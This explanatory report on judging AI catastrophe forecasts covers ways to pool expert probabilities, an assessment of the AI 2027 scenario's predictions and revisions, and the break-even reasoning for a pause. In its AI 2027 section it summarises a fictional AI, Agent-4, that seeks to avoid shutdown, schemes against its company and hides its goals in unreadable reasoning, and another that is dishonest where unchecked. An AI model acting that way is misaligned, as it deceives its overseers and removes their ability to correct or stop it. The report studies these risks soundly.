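The last factor is needed because each expert's figure already includes the starting probability, and multiplying the two would count it twice.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the correct pooling formula depends on where the numbers came from. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, similarly conclude that the choice between the geometric method and multiplication depends on whether the experts have the same information.

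| Method | Result for 0.12% and 20% | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | One expert is right and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | The experts judge the same evidence differently |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 50% | 0.03% | The experts have independent evidence and both started at 50% |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 1% | 2.9% | The experts have independent evidence and both started at 1% |

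Multiplication can produce a result outside the experts' range. If two experts both start at 10% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, the combined probability is 50%, because each has found a separate reason to worry. Multiplication is the wrong method for the two groups here because they had spent weeks reading and debating the same arguments. The choice is therefore between 10% and 1.7%.

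### Arithmetic or geometric

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 blog post, argues for the arithmetic mean. It shows that averaging the probabilities is correct if one expert is well calibrated, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which is which. Suppose one surveyor gives a holiday flat a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3 million, which seems safe, but it would be unwise to sleep there without knowing which surveyor is competent.

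The geometric method can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The method gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An assessor can rescale the results to 100%, but the probability of an outcome then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

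The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it almost ignores differences between very low estimates. If an outsider gives an event 10% and a specialist gives it 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. If the specialist instead says 0.01%, a much stronger claim, the mean is still about 5%, while the geometric result falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

One extreme answer can distort the result of either method. If nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is 1 in 100. If nine experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the tenth says one in a trillion, the geometric method gives 0.9%. Answers this extreme occurred in the 2022 tournament, where the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some participants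 answered exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric result zero.

Another argument for the geometric method is external Bayesianity, which means that the result is the same whether an assessor combines the figures before or after updating them. Suppose the two groups agree that a new observation doubles the odds of catastrophe. The geometric method then gives 3.4% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 18.3% if the assessor combines first and 16.8% if the groups update first. But the observation is also evidence about the experts, since the concerned group had thought it more likely. If the assessor gives that group correspondingly more weight, updating first also gives 18.3%.

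The geometric method has the better record. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat the arithmetic mean on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved scores more than changing the method did.

This record is a good reason to use the geometric method for ordinary forecasting questions, but it is only weak evidence for using it on extinction forecasts. When the forecasts being combined are between 10% and 90%, the two methods' results usually differ by less than three percentage points. When the forecasts are 0.12% and 20%, the results differ by a factor of six, and no resolved questions show which method is more accurate in such a case.

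The arithmetic mean is probably the better choice for these two groups if their disagreement is mainly about which theory of AI development is right. The weights don't have to be equal, however. An assessor who gives the sceptics' theory a 90% chance of being right gets

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is close to the geometric result, but it has the advantage that a reader can see the 90% and dispute it.

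### Who is on the panel

A group's median also depends on how people entered it. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

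People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it, so few of them are invited to such an event. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 25% and the other 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried researchers go into AI safety, and so do 1% of the others. The field then has 50 worried members and nine unworried ones, so its median estimate is 25%, while the median for all 1,000 researchers is 1%.

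The selection does not show that the 25% median is too high. Some people may have joined the field because they examined the evidence closely and found it alarming, which would make the panel better informed as well as more worried. We can't tell from the median alone whether this explains the estimate. A panel of people who build AI products could have the opposite bias, and Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

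The summit question also covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause. One respondent expected most of the danger to come from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad. The 25% is therefore not directly comparable with an estimate of extinction from AI.

Anyone who quotes a panel's median should also say who invited the members, how many declined, and how many answers the organisers left out. The summit's organisers acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented was another source of bias.

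### Why ten experts may count as fewer than two

One reader of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the group was selected this way but thought many had answered before reading the memos. Even without memos, people in one field tend to read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues.

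Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much this reduces the value of extra experts. Suppose J experts are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

The average of n independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts the panel is worth:

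n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten experts are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Fifty-nine are worth only about 1.65, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If all the experts rely on a paper that contains a mistake, asking more of them doesn't correct it.

A correlation of 0.6 between experts' judgments is not unusual. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising from the same data, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures may exaggerate the correlation between experts' errors, because judgments can also correlate highly when the experts are all right. Nobody can measure the correlation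 between errors in forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the errors are unknown.

Kauk's 241 language models are an extreme case, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Even among people, agreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose questions had known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

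An assessor can ask each expert which sources most influenced their estimate. If ten experts name the same three papers, reading those papers will be more useful than interviewing an eleventh expert from the same circle. Someone from another field may add more, even if that person is less accurate individually, because their mistakes are less likely to match everyone else's.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

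A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report this. It uses mathematics that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star on six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are certainly blank. You might put the probability at one in three, but that is only the share among the sides you have seen.

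Lohn calls the 1/6 "belief" and the 4/6 "plausibility". The information about the die can be written as a triplet:

[certain of a star, certain of no star, ignorance] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]

For AI, the triplet [C, N, I] gives the weight of evidence for catastrophe, the weight of evidence against it, and ignorance, adding up to 1. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn converts the triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

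p = C / (C + N)

Experts with very different knowledge can therefore give the same number. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] says 25% and claims to know everything relevant, as if describing a fair four-sided die. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also says 25%, but has almost no evidence either way. This second expert assigns catastrophe a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. An official might respond to the first expert by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research.

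Two experts may give different probabilities of catastrophe but agree about the evidence for it. Before their discussions, the sceptics gave a probability of about 0.1% and the concerned group about 25%. Lohn points out that these figures could come from the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both contain the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, so the groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Judging by the arguments they gave, Lohn thinks the two groups probably did differ in belief.

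### Combining two experts' triplets

Lohn next considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. Suppose each is certain that the remainder is evidence against it, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Both rules that Lohn uses begin by multiplying the parts:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

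Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it adds up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is similar under the two rules, at 4.2% and 3%, but plausibility is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's.

How the analyst interprets the original figures matters even more. The analyst could treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance instead of as belief that the catastrophe won't happen. Or the analyst may trust each expert only 30%, multiply the figures for and against by 0.3, and count the other 70% as ignorance.

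| Reading of 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the geometric method. At the 30% reliability, this version gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of about 75%.

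### Problems with the proposal

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer when both experts start from 50%, so the rule has treated 15% and 20% as two independent pieces of evidence that lower the probability. If the experts had started from 1% and separate evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, multiplying the odds would give about 81%. The triplets contain no starting probability, so a reader can't tell that the answer depends on one.

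Yager's rule can create ignorance that neither expert reported. If both experts report [0.20, 0.80, 0], they agree exactly, but the rule computes a conflict of 0.32 and assigns it to ignorance.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule for discarding conflict. Suppose one expert gives human extinction 99% and survival without control of the future 1%, while another gives continued human control 99% and survival without control 1%. Dempster's rule makes survival without control certain because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible, even though both thought it very unlikely. The inputs are partly responsible, since each expert has ruled out what the other expects, and multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. But assessors of AI forecasts have to deal with strong conflict, and Yager's rule handles it better here by assigning 99.99% to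 ignorance.

Turning a triplet back into a probability is also a choice. Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. The mathematician Philippe Smets instead proposed splitting ignorance equally between the possible outcomes, which Tammet and colleagues describe as the pignistic rule. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Lohn's formula gives 25% and the pignistic rule gives

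0.001 + 0.996/2 = 49.9%

No evidence supports either assumption, and both lead to strange results. If someone has the slightest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%. The pignistic answer depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into "AI goes well" and "AI progress stops", the 49.9% falls to about 33%, although the evidence is the same.

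Finally, all the inputs are still opinions. Lohn accepts that officials should be as sceptical of an expert's figure for the strength of the evidence as of a p(doom), and that experts have had less practice in giving such figures. These figures would also be harder to check, because almost no later observation could count against a report of 99.6% ignorance. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately. The triplet communicates risk well when an expert states it directly, but an analyst who works it out from a published p(doom) is mostly inventing it.

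### Reporting a range

Reporting a range of probabilities is a simpler way to show uncertainty than merging the two groups' figures. An assessor can write "0.12% to 20%" and give the argument behind each end. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the philosophical literature, treats such imprecise probabilities as an alternative to the averaging and multiplying methods.

A range needs no combination rule and shows the disagreement. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability after conflicting experts' estimates are combined. In the example with estimates of 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule puts both belief and plausibility at 4.2%, lower than either expert's estimate.

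The assessor has to say what a range of probabilities means. It may be the spread between experts, or the results one expert gets from different assumptions, like Carlsmith's 1% to 40%. A range that covers every expert can widen but never narrow as the assessor asks more of them, so a few extreme answers can make it useless. If it runs from 0% to 100%, even strong evidence won't narrow it, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

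A range also loses information that a triplet contains. "Between 1% and 30%" could come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides or from one with hardly any. For most readers, the best solution is a range with a short account of the evidence for and against, without the combination rules. How an official should act on a range also depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

### Questions for any expert

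Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability and add questions about the evidence on each side. With ignorance asked about directly, an assessor can put these questions to anyone who gives an estimate:

1. How strong is the evidence that this catastrophe will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it will not?
3. How much of what you would need to know is unknown?

An alarmed expert might cite the July 2026 incident as evidence for catastrophe and the better test results of newer models as evidence against it, then say that most of what matters about superintelligence is unknown. A reassuring expert might agree with all of this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The assessor should ask both how they got from what is unknown to a probability. Assuming that catastrophe is unlikely because so much is unknown needs as much support as assuming, for the same reason,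 that the chance is perhaps one in four.

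## A full assessment of one forecast: AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It contains many dated predictions, and people can now grade the early ones. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project. Co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Alexander turned their material into a story.

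### The story and its two parts

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Each system helps to design a better one, so progress keeps accelerating. *AI 2027* gives these dates for the version in which nobody slows down:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best programmer's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
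| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all the thinking that AI research requires |
| November 2027 | AI that is vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's systems in February 2027, which makes the American government reluctant to slow down. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the company could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and avoid shutdown, and is willing to scheme against the company.

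The story then has two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down, deals with the problem and builds systems that people can control.

An assessor should treat *AI 2027* as two forecasts. The first gives dates for the steps leading to AI that automates AI research. The second is that a catastrophe will follow if that AI has the wrong goals and development does not slow.

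### What the authors claimed

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the event has a 75% chance of not happening in 2027.

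Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

The authors were also unsure how fast the final stage would go. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

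AI 2027's introduction gives no probability for either ending. This is the largest gap in the forecast, because a reader can't tell whether the authors thought the race ending had a 10% chance or a 70% chance if Agent-4 were built. The exact story was always very unlikely because it has so many details. Lifland acknowledges that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones are useful even when improbable.

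### Grading the predictions for 2025

The authors published their own grades on 12 February 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the predictions with numbers was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. This figure is a pace multiplier. In its simplest form,

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time the real world took to reach it

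For example, the scenario's leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the actual pace was roughly 0.4 times the scenario's.

AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate would reach $18 billion, and it reached slightly more, about $20 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

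The overall grade depends on how the grader averages. Of the 15 numerical predictions, seven were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. For example, if seven computing predictions scored 100%, and four other categories each contained two predictions that scored 50%, the mean would be 73% across predictions but 60% across categories.

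This choice moves the forecast by a year. AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 84% of the predicted pace, it would take about 27 months and arrive in July 2027, while at 58% it would take about 40 months and arrive in July 2028. The authors have a sensible reason to average by category: they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. They later revised the 65% to about 75%, and in August 2026 they estimated 70% to 90%.

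An error in AI 2027's original graph of METR's "time horizon" affected one grade. This measure is the length of the coding tasks an AI model can complete, in terms of how long they take skilled people. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a correct trajectory from the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published one. A strict grader would use 0.66, because it compares progress with the published prediction.

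AI 2027 did worst on the variable that matters most to its story, how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors scored it at about 17% of the predicted pace. They explain that they had overestimated the speedup that already existed in early 2025, and that it then grew about as expected. This is a fair explanation, but it also means they misjudged the situation at the time they were writing.

The authors judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on track. Some of these were easy to get right. For instance, OpenBrain's written rules for its models' behaviour resembled documents that companies already had in April 2025. AI 2027 also predicted that by late 2025 AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. The authors list Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, but they are unsure whether it counts,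 since users had partly prompted it.

### Other people's grades

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found events about one month behind the forecast, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Taking six months to make five months of predicted progress is 83% of the planned pace, so this result is nearer to the authors' grade than "one month behind" suggests. The reviewer also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

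The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* before publication and contributed the most cautious of the accompanying forecasts, with a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to cause delays. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of the company's forecasters says that the scenario had seemed far-fetched but that he now finds parts of it "scarily close" to reality. He moved his own date to 2031.

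His best example is hacking. In the scenario, a model trained to write code and browse the web becomes a good hacker as a side effect. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic then gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as OpenBrain, the fictional company in the scenario, withholds Agent-2.

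Some of his other matches are loose. In the scenario, the government's security checks push people sympathetic to AI safety out of OpenBrain. The forecaster compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its terms, but the scenario contains no such quarrel between the government and a leading company. A reader who looks for parallels afterwards will find some in a story this long, even if the story is wrong. The forecaster recognises that a story is hard to grade, and he also mentions a miss, which is that China does not appear to be playing a major role. A one-year change is a reasonable response to this kind of evidence.

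### How the dates moved

The authors have changed their forecasts several times:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
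| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 because they had improved their forecasting models and progress was slightly slower than they had expected. In April 2026 they moved the dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including results from new AI models and a faster trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

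He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reason is weaker than the others because the required horizon is a judgement, whereas the doubling time comes from measurements that other people can repeat. Lowering the required horizon brought the date closer without any change in the trend.

By August the authors had found another way to set the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, a quantity they call coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that people work twice as fast. Their simple version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

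months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028.

The answer is sensitive to the present uplift, and estimates of it vary widely. METR's trial of late-2025 tools found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) called the data unreliable. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic in April averaged 4. If the present uplift is 1.2, the same formula gives 33 months, a year later than Kokotajlo's estimate.

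### METR's estimate of acceleration

The November revision came mainly from one report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

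| Measure | Speed of progress since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's judgement applies to "well-specified tasks", and AI's performance on such tasks may improve faster than its ability to choose good research questions. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

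Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so the report is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

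For AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers' labour by much more than two times. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If AI mainly speeds up the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that the speed-up in labour is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

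Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

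The lead over the scenario disappears at 1.3, the lower end of METR's range for the real acceleration. Attributing 80% of METR's central estimate of an extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed of about 1.7. The comparable figure in the scenario is about 1.45, because AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and algorithms account for about half of progress. But the same 80% share gives a speed of only 1.24 at the lower end, and 1.32 with the estimate for all developers. Both would put reality behind *AI 2027*. This conversion is rough, but "five months ahead" is a central estimate with a wide range around it.

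The result was unlikely under the forecasters' model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Someone who had fully trusted that model should have doubted both it and METR's measurement. To raise a 4% probability to an even chance, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with a speedup that large as with a smaller one. The forecasters didn't trust the model that much, and they had other evidence, but they could not settle on why the model had been wrong.

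Most of the prediction methods used gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusually fast, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### Updating or moving the target?

The revisions are mostly legitimate updating. The forecasters moved their timelines both earlier and later, explained why, and published the old forecasts beside the new ones. They lengthened their timelines in 2025, even though keeping to the date in the title would have been better publicity.

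However, the milestones differ. The original superhuman coder had to match the best engineer at every coding task while being faster and cheaper. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than either. It currently counts as reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Going from a coder in 2027 to a researcher in 2027 is therefore a substantive change in the forecast, even though the year is the same. In August, Kokotajlo's model gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

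The condition about a deliberate slowdown could also make the forecast hard to refute. The condition is reasonable, since what companies can do differs from what they will choose to do. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry in September to slow down. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the forecasters could attribute the miss to some modest restraint by the companies. They should say now how large a slowdown would have to be to account for a miss.

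### The original timeline model

In June 2025 titotal, who works as a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the version titotal criticised, each took 10% less. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings then take

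T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 10T. With T at five months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. At a constant five months each, that is 55 months, but with shrinking doublings it is 34. If current AI could manage only one-minute tasks, the constant trend would need another 30 months, while the superexponential one would need only seven more. Since a sixtyfold error in the starting point changes the superexponential result so little, that result does not depend much on evidence about how capable AI is today.

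titotal objected that the authors had neither justified this curve nor shown that it fitted past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to the critique, agrees that the curve looked suspicious. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to nearly zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is less convinced and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

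AI 2027's forecasters defended publishing the model even if it was flawed, because it exposed their reasoning and let people like titotal criticise it. They released an updated version in June 2025, which titotal thought fixed some problems but left most of them. In July they reported that their changes had moved the median back by a year and a half, and in December they corrected the graph.

The data from 2026 support acceleration more than they support the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without making every later doubling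 shorter, so this evidence doesn't establish the curve that titotal criticized.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues conceded part of the criticism, writing that the time-horizon method "has huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs and experts disagree strongly about superexponential growth. Titotal was right that the original model could not justify its dates. Those dates may still turn out to be nearly correct, since a forecaster with a bad model can have good judgement.

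### What success on capabilities shows about catastrophe

The forecast about capabilities has done well so far. Anyone who dismissed it as fantasy in 2025 should take the rest of its timeline more seriously. But none of the four milestones was due before March 2027, so the most important claims remain untested. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it mostly extends existing trends.

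The grades provide almost no evidence about the catastrophe. Every graded prediction comes before the story splits, so a perfect score would not make the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending.

If today's most capable AI models are not scheming, that does not settle the matter, because both Kokotajlo and his critics would expect it. In the scenario, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 is dishonest where nobody can check its answers but does not plot against its developers. Only Agent-4 does that, in September 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also fits both views. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

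The first forecast can still affect a reader's probability of catastrophe, because it bears on how soon dangerous systems might exist. Suppose that the November evidence raises a reader's probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60%. A worried reader who gives catastrophe a 30% chance if such a system arrives by then, and 10% otherwise, should go from 14% to 22%. A sceptic who gives 1% and 0.5% should go from 0.6% to 0.8%. Even if both become certain that the system will arrive in 2027, the worried reader will be at 30% and the sceptic at 1%, because they disagree about what it would do.

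AI 2027 contains one early test of that disagreement. In the scenario, by spring 2027 OpenBrain's systems think in long strings of numbers that people can't read instead of written English, which makes it much harder to notice that Agent-4 has the wrong goals. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to detect and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic". If a company automates its research in 2027 with systems like that, the capability forecast will have succeeded, but the race ending should be considered less likely.

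## Deciding whether to slow or pause

Checking a forecast such as *AI 2027* gives an official only a probability of catastrophe, or a range of probabilities. The decision to slow or pause AI development also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much of the risk a slowdown or pause would remove, and what society would lose by it.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development continues, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. A pause costs C whatever happens and removes a fraction r of the risk, so the probability falls from p to p(1 − r). The pause prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, and it is worth its cost when this is more than C:

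p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a pause causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and the pause reduces the risk by a fifth, the break-even probability is 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%.

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of about 0.4%, while Hubinger gives it more than 10% within a decade. The pause causes a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.08 if the probability is 0.4%, or 2 if it is 10%. Two officials who hold these different estimates but agree about everything else should therefore make opposite decisions.

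They could also disagree about the pause while agreeing about p, because the formula multiplies p by r. If the pause removes half the risk, the break-even probability falls to 2%. If it removes a twentieth, the break-even probability rises to 20%. A pause that removes less than 1% of the risk would not be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain. Lists of p(doom) values contain no estimates of r, so they aren't enough to decide whether to pause. To estimate r, forecasters have to compare the same world with and without a pause, as Karger and colleagues recommend.

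C and L depend partly on value judgments. C includes the benefits of AI that a pause would delay, and L depends on whether future generations count. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions, because they have different objectives, constraints and attitudes to risk.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The break-even formula applies the expected-value rule, which is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and choose the option with the lowest total. Under deep uncertainty, some analysts prefer rules that don't use probabilities. The table gives the losses from two options in three possible states of the world.

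| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Pausing backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause | 81 | 1 | 120 |

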